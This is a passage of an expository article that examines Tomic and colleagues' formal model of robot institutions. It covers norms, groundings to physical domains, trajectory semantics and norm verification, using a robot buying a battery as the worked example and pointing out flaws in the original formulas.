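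Suppose the seller must hand over goods unless the shop is closed. A triple describes somebody doing something, so it can't express that the shop is closed, which is a state. If the condition were an action, a qualifier could relate two triples, as the "while" norm in the guided tour links the leader's guiding to the followers' assistance. For a state, the designer has to invent a qualifier such as mustUnlessClosed and put the test for closure into its meaning, so a person reading the institution would see only the name. Four qualifiers and three possible conditions could require twelve new names, and combining conditions could require more. Alternatively, the robot could ignore the whole institution when the shop is closed. Pereira's institutions had conditions for starting and stopping, but the tuple has none, so this instruction would have to be written outside the tuple.

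The earlier version of the paper has an example of a rule hidden in this way. In a children's game, a runner visits letters on the floor and must say a word that begins with each one. The institution contains the norm at((Runner, SayWord, Letter)), and Tomic and colleagues define "at" in this game to mean that the word has to match the letter where the runner is standing. Because the norm looks like it is about location, someone reading the list of norms would be unlikely to look for the game's central rule in the definition of "at".

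A sanction is a norm about breaking another norm, but triples can contain only roles, actions and artifacts, not norms. The nearest equivalent is a qualifier that takes two triples, orElse((Buyer, Pay, PayForm), (Seller, Ban, Buyer)), and means that at least one of the two actions must happen. On its own, this makes a ban an acceptable alternative to paying, so a thief whom Sally bans has complied. If N1 stays in force, the thief has broken a norm whatever Sally does, and she breaks one too if she does not ban him. That is closer to a real sanction, although the institution still does not mark the ban as a response to the theft.

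Tomic and colleagues left sanctions for later, but researchers on software agents had treated them as more urgent. Fornara and Colombetti (2008) argue that in an open system, where nobody can take compliance for granted, sanctions make behaviour predictable enough that taking part is rational. Gâteau, Khadraoui and colleagues, who extend MOISE+ for electronic contracts, also discuss sanctions in *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting*. A shop with human customers is an open system in this sense. Punishing a robot may serve no purpose, but the robot might need to know what Sally is entitled to do to a customer who hasn't paid.

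Finally, some norms concern motives. A seller should recommend a battery because it suits the customer, not because it earns a commission. This can be written in the format as sincerely((Seller, Recommend, Goods)), but someone has to define "sincerely" in terms of recorded properties of the setting, such as positions, objects and active behaviours. None of these reveals a motive. If the seller is a robot, a program could record the goal its planner was pursuing when it made the recommendation, which might serve as a substitute. No such record exists for a human seller like Sally, so a program could check the norm only for the robot, even though it could apply to both.

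## Grounding: what counts as what in a physical setting

The trading institution obliges a buyer to pay, but it doesn't specify who the buyer is or what physical movement counts as paying. To add this information, Tomic and colleagues describe the physical setting separately, as a domain, and then pair the names in the institution with things in the domain. They call this pairing a grounding.

### Describing the shop

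A domain is a tuple of five sets:

*D* = ⟨*A*, *O*, *B*, *F*, *R*⟩

In the earlier version of the paper, where the buyer is a Nao robot, the shop's domain contains:

- Agents (*A*): Nao, Sally and a TurtleBot, which is a small wheeled robot.
- Objects (*O*): cash, a credit card, a battery, a motor and a cash register.
- Behaviours (*B*): give, take and move to.
- Affordances (*F*): triples of an agent, a behaviour, and an object or another agent. The triple (Nao, give, cash) means that Nao is able to give cash.
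- State variables (*R*): properties whose values can change. For example, active(give, Nao) is true while Nao is giving something, and the value of usedObject(give, Nao) is the thing it gives.

A robot's software can start and stop a behaviour such as "give", whereas an action such as "pay" exists only in the institution.

The shop has 17 affordances. Nao and Sally can each give and take the cash, the card, the battery and the motor, and Nao can also move to the cash register. The TurtleBot has no affordances, and Sally has none for moving to the cash register. These gaps cause no problems in the example, but they show that the set is a designer's claim about what agents can do, which may be wrong or incomplete. An affordance is a standing ability, so (Nao, give, cash) remains in the set when Nao has no cash.

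The state variables determine which norms anyone can check. The shop has eight, and all of them concern Nao or Sally giving or taking something. None records a position, so nobody could check a norm that Nao must stand at the counter while paying until a designer added a variable for position.

### Pairing names with things

A grounding has three parts. The role grounding pairs roles with agents, the action grounding pairs actions with behaviours, and the artifact grounding pairs artifacts with objects. For the sale between Nao and Sally, the pairs are:

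| Name in the institution | Kind | Thing in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | role | Nao |
| Seller | role | Sally |
| Pay | action | give |
| ReceiveGoods | action | take |
| ReceivePayment | action | take |
| GiveGoods | action | give |
| PayForm | artifact | cash |
| Goods | artifact | battery |

To use the institution elsewhere, a designer changes the pairs and keeps the norms. In an example from Tomic and colleagues, children who want to play football in a meadow use two trees as goalposts and the meadow as the field, and choose Tom as goalkeeper. A robot without legs could join in if the designer paired kicking with a "push" behaviour.

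In the shop, "give" counts as both paying and handing over goods, which is sensible because Nao doesn't need a special arm movement for money. The pairs don't record who gives what, so the norms have to separate the two cases. A norm about the buyer paying applies to Nao's giving, and a norm about the seller handing over goods applies to Sally's.

That is enough for a simple exchange, but it fails when Sally has to give change. Suppose the battery costs eight euros and Nao hands her a ten-euro note. When she gives Nao two euros, this counts as handing over goods because she is the seller. N8 requires that what the seller gives is the goods, so Sally breaks it by giving the correct change. Nao would similarly break N5 by returning a faulty battery, because this would count as paying with a battery. A designer could define separate behaviours for giving change and returning goods, but then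 sensors would have to tell them apart.

The two versions of the paper treat role grounding differently. In the earlier one, it is a function from agents to roles because, according to Tomic and colleagues, one agent cannot play several roles. An agent can have no role, as is the case for the TurtleBot. The action and artifact groundings are relations, or sets of pairs in which any name may appear more than once, because one behaviour can serve as several actions and one object as several artifacts.

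The later version makes role grounding a relation too, and so does *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019), which applies the model to robots that learn. The original restriction was probably too strict, since a parent may both play in a children's game and referee it. But the relation also allows Roby to be both the buyer and the seller in the same sale.

### What it means to count as something

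Tomic and colleagues connect grounding with the formula "X counts as Y in context C", citing Searle's *What is an institution?* (2005). For example, putting a piece of paper in a box can count as voting in an election. Behaviours that count as institutional actions in this way have what Tomic and colleagues call institutional power.

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, explains the idea by comparing a knife with a twenty-dollar bill. A knife can cut because of its physical structure, but the bill can buy things only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function.

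Searle distinguishes two kinds of rules. Regulative rules govern behaviour that would exist without them, such as driving, which people could do without a rule about which side of the road to use. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C" and create new facts, such as the fact that someone has paid. In the trading institution, the norms are mostly regulative, and the grounding provides the constitutive rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws seem to be purely regulative. Searle denies that driving on the right is an institution in the way money and property are, because it doesn't create rights and duties as they do.

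Searle calls these rights and duties deontic powers and considers them the defining feature of institutions. He thinks they give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. His 2015 paper replies to Hindriks and Guala, who argue that constitutive rules reduce to regulative ones. In their simplified example, owning land consists of a pair of strategies for two people: use the land if you occupied it first, and don't use it if the other person did. Searle objects that no set of instructions like this amounts to a right, because an owner may use the land but doesn't have to.

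The robotics model seems closer to Hindriks and Guala's view than to Searle's, even though it borrows his formula. If a designer substitutes the grounding into the norms, the institutional words disappear and only requirements about giving and taking remain. For example, Nao must give cash before it takes the battery. These requirements may be all a robot needs to complete a sale.

But nothing in the domain records that the battery then belongs to Nao or its owner. If Sally snatched the battery back, the grounding would count this as a seller taking payment in the form of a battery, which breaks N7. It would count her politely accepting a return the same way. A state variable for ownership would distinguish these cases, but it would differ from the other variables because no sensor can detect who owns a battery.

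### From "consent" to form 32

In law, the step from an abstract term to a concrete one can have exceptions and several stages. Grossi and Dignum point out in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions* that vague norms are easier to keep stable because they cover many situations. However, someone then has to work out what they mean in practice. A norm might forbid discrimination by age, but a software agent is unlikely to have an action called "discriminate" that a programmer could block.

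Their main examples come from Dutch rules on police registers and Spanish rules on organ transplants. In Spain, a living donor must consent before a transplant, and signing form 32 counts as consenting. Wearing a red hat presumably would not. Grossi and Dignum write such a connection as a translation rule:

□ᵢ*A* ⇒ □ⱼ*B*, with *i* < *j*

Here *i* and *j* are levels of abstractness, and *j* is the more abstract. If *A* (signing the form) is true at level *i*, one may conclude that *B* (consenting) is true at level *j*, unless this leads to a contradiction. This allows for exceptions such as signing form 32 under threat, which does not count as consenting. A rule about threats takes priority over the general rule because it is more specific.

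Rules can also chain across several institutions. In another of their examples, Spanish hospitals must check that a donor is of legal age. Under general Spanish law, being eighteen counts as being of legal age, and at a hospital in Valencia, a suitable identity document counts as proof that someone is eighteen. The hospital could presumably accept a new kind of document without a change in the law.

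A grounding is much simpler. It goes from institution to domain in one step, and its pairs have no exceptions. If Sally threatens to smash Nao unless it hands over its cash, handing over the cash still counts as paying. The "context C" in Searle's formula is just the choice of institution and domain. A designer can replace the grounding when circumstances change, and Tomic and colleagues say this is necessary if children join or leave a football game. But the model can't express a rule about when to replace it.

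Grossi and Dignum's logic, however, doesn't represent what an agent can physically do, which matters a great deal for a robot. They acknowledge that it also doesn't rule out absurd translations, such as the red hat, and they planned to use formal definitions of concepts to exclude them.

### Who has to accept the cash?

In their 2019 paper, Tomic and colleagues claim that grounding "realizes the count-as concept". Grounding supplies the X and the Y, but it leaves out the collective acceptance that, for Searle, turns paper into money. A designer who pairs PayForm with cash records that cash counts as payment but does not make it so. In their 2018 experiments, the team paired PayForm with a yellow sponge, which was fine for a demonstration even though shops would not have accepted it as payment.

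In *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, the philosopher Raimo Tuomela says that collective acceptance, in standard cases, requires people to accept something as members of a group and for the group, and to be collectively committed to what they have accepted. Typing a pair into a file meets none of these conditions.

One reply is that a grounding describes what people accept, and the description can be true or false. People were using money long before Nao arrived, so Nao doesn't have to turn anything into money. It only needs to know what Sally will take, as a tourist does. If Sally's shop stops taking cash, the pair of PayForm and cash becomes false and someone should correct it.

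It also helps that Nao's task is narrow. Mäki (2021) argues in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money* that money as an institution depends on a larger institutional structure, so acceptance directed at money alone can't explain it. But he allows that Searle's account may shed light on currencies and particular pieces of money. Nao only has to deal with the pieces and can leave the larger structure to banks and governments.

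This reply seems right for a robot that joins an existing human practice, although someone still has to keep the description accurate. In the 2018 experiments, people supplied the grounding in advance. Tomic and colleagues list inferring the grounding from observation as a separate problem, which they call recognition.

The reply is less convincing for roles. Whether Nao is a buyer depends on whether Sally, and perhaps a court, would accept that a robot can owe money and own a battery. If they regard Nao's owner as the buyer, the pair of Buyer and Nao is false, and Nao is only running an errand. If robots came to trade mainly with each other, it isn't clear whose acceptance would count.

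### Admissible groundings

Tomic and colleagues do not test whether a grounding matches what people accept. They test whether the agents are able to do what their roles require. Let *A*(*role*) be the set of agents paired with a role, *B*(*act*) the behaviours paired with an action, and *O*(*art*) the objects paired with an artifact. An obligation norm *q*((*role*, *act*, *art*)) is executable if

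∀*a* ∈ *A*(*role*) ∃(*b*, *o*) ∈ *B*(*act*) × *O*(*art*) : (*a*, *b*, *o*) ∈ *F*

In words, every agent in the role can carry out at least one suitable behaviour on at least one suitable object. When an obligation is directed at another role, as in "the follower must follow the leader", the affordance must have an agent in that other role as its object.

A grounding is admissible if every obligation norm is executable and the number of agents in each role is within the limits of the cardinality norm. The second condition matters because "every buyer can pay" is trivially true when there are no buyers.

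Their checking algorithm treats N1, must((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)), as follows:

1. It looks up the agents paired with Buyer and finds Nao.
2. It looks up the behaviours paired with Pay and finds "give".
3. It looks up the objects paired with PayForm and finds cash.
4. It checks whether (Nao, give, cash) is in the set of affordances. It is, so N1 is executable.

If there were more behaviours or objects, the algorithm would try combinations until one worked, and it would reject the norm if any buyer had none that worked. The other three obligations need the affordances (Nao, take, battery), (Sally, take, cash) and (Sally, give, battery), which are all in the set. There is also exactly one buyer and one seller, so the grounding is admissible. With the TurtleBot as buyer, the check would fail at step 4.

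This test is useful before anyone starts moving, but it is easy to pass. If a designer accidentally swaps the artifacts, so that the battery is the payment and the cash is the goods, the grounding is still admissible because Nao and Sally can each give and take both items.

The test also checks each obligation separately. Suppose cash and cards both count as payment, but Nao can give only a card and Sally can take only cash. Each can fulfil their own obligation with some form of payment, so the grounding passes the test even though they can't trade with each other.

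The test is even weaker for people, because in their experiments Tomic and colleagues leave human affordances out of the printed set and assume that humans can carry out every behaviour. A child who can't reach the counter would therefore qualify as a buyer.

### The catcher's missing affordance

The letter game in the earlier version of the paper provides a harder test, because one of its obligations is directed at another role: must((Catcher, Catch, Runner)). In the first grounding, the catcher is mbot11, a robot developed in a European research project, and the runner is a TurtleBot. The action Catch is paired with a behaviour named followGradient. By the definition, the set of affordances therefore needs to contain

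(mbot11, followGradient, turtlebot1)

The only printed affordance for this behaviour is (mbot11, followGradient, RFIDFloor), whose object is the floor. On a strict reading, the catcher's obligation is therefore not executable and the grounding is not admissible. Tomic and colleagues nevertheless state that the grounding is admissible because mbot11 is capable of followGradient, although their own definition also requires the right object.

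mbot11 is physically able to act as a catcher. The floor contains radio tags, and the runner carries a tag reader, under its body or, for a person, in a special shoe. The tags provide a gradient that leads mbot11 to the reader. According to the paper, mbot11 can't go to a chosen location and can only follow another agent, but a catcher only needs to follow. The simplest explanation is that the designers forgot a triple. When a child replaces the TurtleBot as runner, the missing triple might be among the affordances "related to human agents" that the paper leaves out for brevity, but this can't explain why the triple is missing for the TurtleBot.

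Adding the triple would satisfy the definition but hide something the printed version gets right. Physically, mbot11 uses the floor, which leads it to the runner only while the runner has the reader. An affordance can't include this condition, so if a child took off the shoe halfway through the game, the set would still list mbot11 as able to follow her, and the grounding would still be admissible.

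The printed algorithm would also need correcting. It searches for objects paired with an artifact, but Runner is a role, so it would find nothing and reject the norm even if the missing triple were added. A literal implementation would fail even earlier, because the set of behaviours contains "gradientMoveTo" where the affordances and the grounding have "followGradient". The later version of the paper replaces the letter game with sales, in which every obligation concerns an artifact. It keeps the definition for obligations directed at another role but doesn't work through an example.

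## What a norm means: the set of trajectories that satisfy it

A grounding replaces "buyer" with Nao and "goods" with a battery, but it leaves words such as "must" and "before" undefined. Tomic and colleagues define them by treating the meaning of a norm, such as "the buyer pays before receiving the goods", as the set of possible courses of events in the shop that comply with it. A program can then check the norm by testing whether what actually happened belongs to that set.

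### States and trajectories

A state gives a value to every state variable in the domain. The state space *S* is the set of all possible combinations of values:

*S* = ∏ *vals*(ρ), for all ρ ∈ *R*

Here ρ is a state variable, and *vals*(ρ) is the set of values it can have. Four of the eight state variables in Nao's shop are either true (⊤) or false (⊥), and the other four have objects as values. If each of the object variables can be any of the shop's five objects, the shop has 2⁴ × 5⁴ = 10,000 states.

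A trajectory is a pair (*I*, τ). *I* is an interval of time points, which are natural numbers, and τ is a function that assigns a state to each point in *I*. It works like a film, with one state per frame. The expression active(give, Nao)(τ(*t*)) = ⊤ means that Nao is giving something in the state at time *t*. In Tomic and colleagues' example of an ordinary sale, the trajectory has four time points:

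| Time | Nao | Sally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | does nothing | does nothing |
| 2 | gives cash | does nothing |
| 3 | gives cash | takes cash |
| 4 | takes the battery | gives the battery |

Let *T* be the set of all trajectories over the domain's state variables. Even with only four time points, the shop has 10,000⁴ of them, or ten million billion. The semantics of a norm, written with double brackets, is a subset of *T*:

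⟦*q*(*stm*₁, …, *stm*ₙ)⟧ ⊆ *T*

*T* includes impossible trajectories, such as those in which Nao and Sally both give away the same battery at once. This isn't a problem when checking recorded trajectories, because only a faulty sensor would produce an impossible one, but planning requires separate knowledge of what is physically possible.

Given an admissible grounding, a trajectory is adherent if it belongs to the set for every norm in the institution. Adding a norm therefore cannot enlarge the set of adherent trajectories. If the norms contradict each other, as when two required actions must each come before the other, no trajectory is adherent. Cardinality norms have no set of trajectories, so one has to read the definition as leaving them to the admissibility test.

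### Formulas for four qualifiers

A designer can define any qualifier as a set of trajectories. A norm about being quiet, for example, could restrict a state variable for the volume of a behaviour. Tomic and colleagues give example formulas for "must", "at", "use" and "before". These have the same content in both versions of the 2018 paper, but a few names differ, such as "usedObject", which became "using" in the later version. As before, *A*(*role*), *B*(*act*) and *O*(*art*) are the agents, behaviours and objects that the grounding pairs with a role, an action and an artifact.

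The formula for "must" is:

⟦must((*role*, *act*, *art*))⟧ = {(*I*, τ) | ∀*a* ∈ *A*(*role*) ∃(*b*, *t*) ∈ *B*(*act*) × *I* : active(*b*, *a*)(τ(*t*)) = ⊤}

The formula requires every agent in the role to carry out, at some moment, at least one behaviour that counts as the action. In the sale above, Nao satisfies N1, the duty to pay, because it is giving something at times 2 and 3. The duty has no deadline except the end of the trajectory. If a couple shopping together were both buyers, each would have to pay under this formula.

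A behaviour can also be active without succeeding. If Nao holds out the cash and drops it, it still satisfies this formula. Tomic and colleagues (2019) suggest using a state variable for successful execution where success matters.

Requiring a behaviour "at some moment" works better for a payment than for a goalkeeper, who could satisfy must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal)) with one save and then stop defending. Tomic and colleagues mention a persistent version of "must", in which the behaviour is active at all times. But if the behaviour is blocking the ball, the goalkeeper would have to keep blocking while the ball was at the other end of the pitch. People expect a goalkeeper to defend whenever the ball threatens the goal, and neither version expresses that.

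The formula for "at" is conditional:

⟦at((*role*, *act*, *art*))⟧ = {(*I*, τ) | ∀(*b*, *a*, *t*) ∈ *B*(*act*) × *A*(*role*) × *I* ∃*o* ∈ *O*(*art*) : active(*b*, *a*)(τ(*t*)) = ⊤ ⟹ position(*b*, *a*)(τ(*t*)) = position(*o*)(τ(*t*))}

A trajectory satisfies an "at" norm if, whenever an agent in the role performs the action, it has the same position as some object that counts as the artifact. A buyer under at((Buyer, Pay, CashRegister)) may pay only at a cash register, but one who never pays also satisfies the norm. Requiring equal positions works when positions are coarse, such as "goal area". The model also allows positions to be coordinates, which would make the norm practically impossible to satisfy, because Nao and the register can't stand on the same spot. Tomic and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead require the agent to be within certain boundaries of the object.

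"Use" has the same form, with objects in place of positions:

⟦use((*role*, *act*, *art*))⟧ = {(*I*, τ) | ∀(*b*, *a*, *t*) ∈ *B*(*act*) × *A*(*role*) × *I* ∃*o* ∈ *O*(*art*) : active(*b*, *a*)(τ(*t*)) = ⊤ ⟹ usedObject(*b*, *a*)(τ(*t*)) = *o*}

The formula requires an agent in the role to use an object that counts as the artifact whenever it performs the action. The earlier version describes this as using "the same object", but the formula allows a different object at each moment. For example, if cash and cards both count as payment, Nao can pay partly with cash and partly with a card. The later version's wording, "an object", matches the formula.

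"Before" relates two triples:

⟦before((*role*₁, *act*₁, *art*₁), (*role*₂, *act*₂, *art*₂))⟧ = {(*I*, τ) | ∀*a*₁ ∈ *A*(*role*₁), *a*₂ ∈ *A*(*role*₂), *b*₁ ∈ *B*(*act*₁), *b*₂ ∈ *B*(*act*₂) : active(*b*₁, *a*₁)(τ(*t*₁)) = ⊤ ∧ active(*b*₂, *a*₂)(τ(*t*₂)) = ⊤ ⟹ *t*₁ < *t*₂}

Neither version of the 2018 paper specifies which times *t*₁ and *t*₂ stand for. They must stand for every pair of times in the interval. If one suitable pair were enough, any trajectory with at least two time points would satisfy the norm, because we could always pick an earlier *t*₁ and a later *t*₂. The 2019 paper adds the missing "for all".

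Read this way, the formula requires every moment of paying to come before every moment of taking goods, so Nao may not hold out the cash with one hand while taking the battery with the other. The length of a time step also matters. If the sensors produce one time point per second, and Nao pays and then takes the battery within the same second, both actions fall on the same time point and the sale breaks the norm even though Nao paid first.

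### The same norms in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a standard language in computer science for describing sequences of states. It was designed for programs that run forever, but a sale ends, so a variant for finite sequences is more suitable. The two most useful operators here are "eventually" and "always". The formula eventually(*p*) is true if *p* holds now or at some later point, and always(*p*) is true if *p* holds now and at every later point. A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first point.

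Let *pay* mean that Nao's "give" behaviour is active, and let *take* mean that its "take" behaviour is active. The 2018 formulas then become:

| Norm | In temporal logic | In words |
|---|---|---|
| must((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)) | eventually(*pay*) | Nao gives something at some point. |
| use((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)) | always(*pay* → Nao is giving cash) | Whatever Nao gives is cash. |
| at((Buyer, Pay, CashRegister)) | always(*pay* → Nao is at the register) | Nao gives things only at the register. |
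| before((Buyer, Pay, PayForm), (Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods)) | always(*take* → always(¬*pay*)) | Once Nao takes something, it does not pay then or later. |

For several agents or behaviours, a designer would write one such formula for each combination and join them with "and" or "or". The 2018 paper has no formula for "mustNot", but always(¬*play*) is the obvious candidate for the referee who must not play on the football field. If this formula left out the artifact, as the one for "must" does, it would also ban her from playing in her own garden for the whole trajectory.

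In the translation, only "must" requires anything to happen. The other three qualifiers only rule things out, so Nao and Sally can satisfy five of the nine trading norms, N5 to N9, by standing still.

Tomic and colleagues chose not to use temporal logic. In the later version, they discuss a framework by Álvarez Napagao that uses it to express norms for software services, and object that the logic supports only qualitative relations in time. It can express that the seller hands over the goods after the payment, but a robot may need to know that this should happen within ten seconds. A designer could express a deadline in temporal logic by listing every step up to it, but this is clumsy, and the list has to change whenever the length of a step does. In a trajectory, times are numbers, so a designer can write *t*₂ − *t*₁ ≤ 10. This is an advantage, but none of the four 2018 formulas uses it.

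### Thieves, motors and regular customers

Suppose Nao takes the battery and leaves without paying. This behavior satisfies the 2018 definition of "before", because no payment comes after the taking. It breaks N1, the duty to pay, so it still violates the institution as a whole. But a designer who wrote only "pay before you take" would have permitted stealing. In ordinary English the phrase means that nobody may take goods without having paid, which the formula does not express.

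The opposite problem arises when Nao buys two batteries one after the other. It pays at time 1, takes a battery at time 2, pays again at time 3 and takes another battery at time 4. Each sale is in the right order, but the second payment comes after Nao takes the first battery, so the trajectory violates the 2018 "before". No customer could complete one purchase and later make another without violating this norm.

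Tomic and colleagues avoid the problem because their example contains only one sale. A designer could likewise give each sale its own trajectory, but then someone has to decide where a sale begins and ends, and the institution has no conditions for that. The alternative is to change the formula. Three possible rules give different results:

- The 2018 rule, under which no payment may come at the same time as or after any taking. It rejects the double purchase and accepts the theft.
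- Whenever Nao takes something, it must have paid at some earlier moment. This accepts the double purchase and rejects the theft, but after one payment Nao may help itself to the rest of the shop. (The 2018 rule allows that too.)
- At every moment, Nao must have made at least as many payments as it has taken items. This prevents the free batteries, but it also rejects a customer who pays once for three items.

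The second rule seems best for a simple shop. A set of trajectories can express the third rule for an unlimited number of purchases, but no single formula of linear temporal logic can, because the logic can't count without limit. The underlying difficulty is that none of the rules connects a payment with the particular goods it pays for.

A similar problem appears with several buyers. In the general formula for "before", *a*₁ and *a*₂ vary independently, so every buyer has to pay before any buyer takes anything. If Tom leaves with his battery and Nao then pays for its own, the norm is broken. When Tomic and colleagues work out N9 for their example, they use the same agent for both actions, which is more sensible. The two readings agree in that example because the trading institution allows only one buyer.

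"Must" has a different weakness. Whether it is satisfied doesn't depend on the artifact, as Tomic and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version. Nao can give a motor as well as cash, and both use the "give" behaviour, so it can satisfy its duty to pay by handing Sally a motor. Only N5, the "use" norm, rules this out. Admissibility does depend on the artifact, so Nao has to be able to give cash to qualify as a buyer, although it doesn't have to give any to satisfy N1.

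This omission matters more in the letter game, in which the runner should say a word for each letter on the floor. The earlier version of the paper claims that must((Runner, SayWord, Letter)) requires this, but under the printed formula one word is enough. The "use" and "at" norms don't change this, because they only restrict the words the runner does say. A runner could go to one letter, say one word, stop, and still meet all its obligations. To get the intended game, the formula would have to require a suitable moment for every object that counts as a letter.

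### Fulfilled, violated or neutral

A yes-or-no verdict is also awkward while a sale is still going on. At time 1 Nao hasn't paid, so the trajectory so far is outside the set for N1, but Nao has done nothing wrong. Tomic and colleagues (2019) therefore give a norm two non-overlapping sets of trajectories, *F* and *V*. The norm is fulfilled if the trajectory is in *F*, violated if it is in *V*, and neutral otherwise. Tomic and colleagues use changes between these states to reward a robot as it learns.

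The new fulfilment set for "before" keeps the 2018 condition and adds that both actions must happen. With one agent and one behaviour for each action, it is:

eventually(*pay*) ∧ eventually(*take*) ∧ always(*take* → always(¬*pay*))

For the violation set, Tomic and colleagues reverse the inequality to *t*₁ ≥ *t*₂ and require that the second action happens. In the shop, this means Nao takes something and no moment of paying comes before any moment of taking. The printed formula also contains the condition *t*₂ = *t*₂′, where *t*₂′ is a moment at which the second action is active. Since *t*₂ stands for every moment in the interval, this would require Nao to be taking goods throughout it. The condition is almost certainly a mistake, and the table leaves it out.

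| What Nao does | "Before" in 2018 | "Before" in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| pays, takes | satisfied | fulfilled |
| takes, pays | not satisfied | violated |
| takes, never pays | satisfied | violated |
| pays, never takes | satisfied | neutral |
| nothing | satisfied | neutral |
| pays, takes, pays, takes | not satisfied | neutral |
| takes, pays, takes | not satisfied | neutral |

The revision clearly improves the treatment of theft, which now violates "before" even without "must". It improves the treatment of the double purchase only slightly. The trajectory isn't in *F*, because the second payment follows the first taking, but it isn't in *V* either, because the first payment comes before a taking. The norm is neutral after Nao's first payment, fulfilled when Nao takes the first battery, and neutral again from the second payment onwards. An adherent trajectory has to fulfil every norm, so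 Nao's trajectory stops being adherent when Nao pays for a second battery.

In the last row, Nao steals a battery, which violates the norm, and then buys another properly, which makes the norm neutral again. Tomic and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, because they explain that taking something without an earlier payment means the norm is "already violated". Their explanation matches the second rule in the list above better than it matches their formula.

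In the 2019 paper's store, the order is reversed, as in a supermarket, and the robot, Robby, gets the goods before paying at the cash register. If Robby has picked up a battery and hasn't paid, "before" is neutral, which is right for a customer standing in a queue. "Before" stays neutral if Robby then leaves without paying, so in one experiment Tomic and colleagues add a norm that the buyer pays before exiting. Leaving with an unpaid battery violates this norm, but so does browsing and leaving with nothing, which shops generally allow.

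Another problem arises when one action has several behaviours. Suppose the designer pairs Pay with both handing over cash and sending a wireless transfer. Either behaviour is enough for "must", but the new "before" seems to require every behaviour paired with the action, so Robby would have to pay by both methods to fulfil it. The formula has a "×" where a "∈" should be, which leaves some doubt, but Tomic and colleagues also refer to all the agents' behaviours when they explain it. The violation set has the same problem. If there were two ways of taking goods, a thief would have to use both before the norm counted as violated. The experiments didn't reveal this because they paired each action with a single behaviour. Requiring just one suitable behaviour for each action would be better.

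The same paper adds a qualifier called "mustUse", which Tomic and colleagues describe as joining "must" and "use". Its formula requires only that the agent perform the action with the right object at some moment. This is weaker than the two norms together, because the agent may also perform the action with other objects. Replacing N8 with mustUse((Seller, GiveGoods, Goods)) would let Sally give Nao its change, as long as she also hands over the battery at some point.

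For an experiment with two robots, Tomic and colleagues introduce "equals" to require that paying and receiving payment happen at the same time. They define it by changing the relation in "before" to *t*₁ = *t*₂. This works in their simulation, where every behaviour takes one step. If both actions lasted from time 2 to time 3, the formula would be false, because it would compare time 2 of one action with time 3 of the other. The designer would need to compare the start and end times of the actions instead, as the 2018 paper does when it works out N9.

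### What trajectories leave out

Two events that differ only in something the state variables don't record produce the same trajectory, so they get the same verdict. Tomic and colleagues point out that the norms a designer can express depend partly on which state variables are available. A designer can easily add a variable for Nao's position, but someone then has to measure that position. In the letter game, "usedObject" records which letter the runner's word belongs to, so when a child plays, a program has to recognise what she said.

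Intentions are harder to measure than positions. Suppose a battery catches on Nao's arm and Nao rolls out of the shop without noticing. With the state variables above, the record could be identical to that of a theft. This may not matter much for planning, since Sally mainly cares whether Nao pays. The difference matters more afterwards, when she has to decide whether to ask Nao to come back or call the police.

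The model also has no degrees of compliance. A trajectory is either adherent or not, so the model treats Nao paying a second late the same as Nao never paying. Some temporal logics used in engineering assign a number to how close a sequence came to breaking a formula, and a similar measure could separate these two cases.

Counting broken norms can give absurd results, although it would be simpler. If Nao takes a battery from the counter and leaves, three of the nine trading norms go unmet under the 2018 formulas: Nao hasn't paid, and Sally has neither received a payment nor given any goods. Suppose instead that Nao buys a battery, finds it faulty, and returns it for a refund. Returning the battery breaks N5 and N7, as before, and also N9, because Nao gives something after taking goods. The refund breaks N8 when Sally gives the money and N6 when Nao takes it. Unless the designer makes an exception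 for returns, the return and refund together break five norms, two more than the theft.

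## Checking behaviour against an institution and planning behaviour that complies

An adherent trajectory has to belong to the set of every norm in the institution, so a proper sale has to belong to nine sets at once. In symbols, a trajectory (*I*, τ) adheres if

(*I*, τ) ∈ ⟦*norm*⟧ for every *norm* ∈ *Norms*

An admissible grounding doesn't guarantee adherence. It establishes that Sally can hand over a battery, but as Tomic and colleagues point out, it can't show whether she actually does so after taking the cash.

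Some admissible groundings have no adherent trajectory. If a careless designer pairs both Pay and ReceiveGoods with both "give" and "take", the grounding is still admissible, because extra behaviours can only make the admissibility test easier to pass. But each behaviour then counts as paying and receiving goods at once, so Nao can never pay before it receives.

### What is given and what is sought

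The model has five components: an institution, a grounding, a trajectory, a domain and the norm semantics. Tomic and colleagues classify the problems a program might solve according to which of these components the program already has. The earlier version of their 2018 paper lists seven such problems.

| Problem | What the program has | What it looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | all five | whether the trajectory adheres | Did a defender go offside? |
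| Planning with a fixed grounding | all but the trajectory | an adherent trajectory | How should Nao time its giving and taking? |
| Planning with a free grounding | institution, domain, semantics | an admissible grounding and an adherent trajectory | Who should buy, with what, and when? |
| Grounding | institution, domain, semantics | an admissible grounding | Who can kick a ball and so be a player? |
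| Recognition | all but the grounding | the grounding | What is the role of the person standing in front of the goal? |
| Relational learning | all but the semantics | what a norm means | What does it mean to "use" a form of payment? |
| Institution learning or recognition | trajectory, domain, semantics | an institution and its grounding | Are two people with a ball playing football, basketball or tennis? |

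The later version has a single row for planning and mentions in the text that a planner may also have to choose the grounding. It describes verification as a basic step in all the other problems. That seems right for most of them, but finding an admissible grounding doesn't require examining any trajectory.

Verification can help a program recognise who is playing which role. Suppose the program sees Nao give Sally cash and then take a battery from her, and has to work out who is the buyer. It could first try Nao as the buyer and the cash as payment, then Sally as the buyer, with the battery as payment and the cash as goods. The second grounding breaks N9, because Sally receives her goods before she pays. Both groundings satisfy all the other norms, so the program needs N9 to identify Nao as the buyer. In a shop where customers take the battery before paying, the same program would wrongly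 identify Sally as the buyer.

Relational learning is harder than it appears in the table, because a single trajectory fits many meanings. If Nao gives cash once, "use" could mean that everything it gives must be cash, or only that it must give cash at some point. The program would need examples of other sales, preferably including some labelled as wrong.

Tomic and colleagues work out verification in detail and treat planning mainly through examples. The 2018 paper only describes the recognition and learning problems.

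### Norms as constraints

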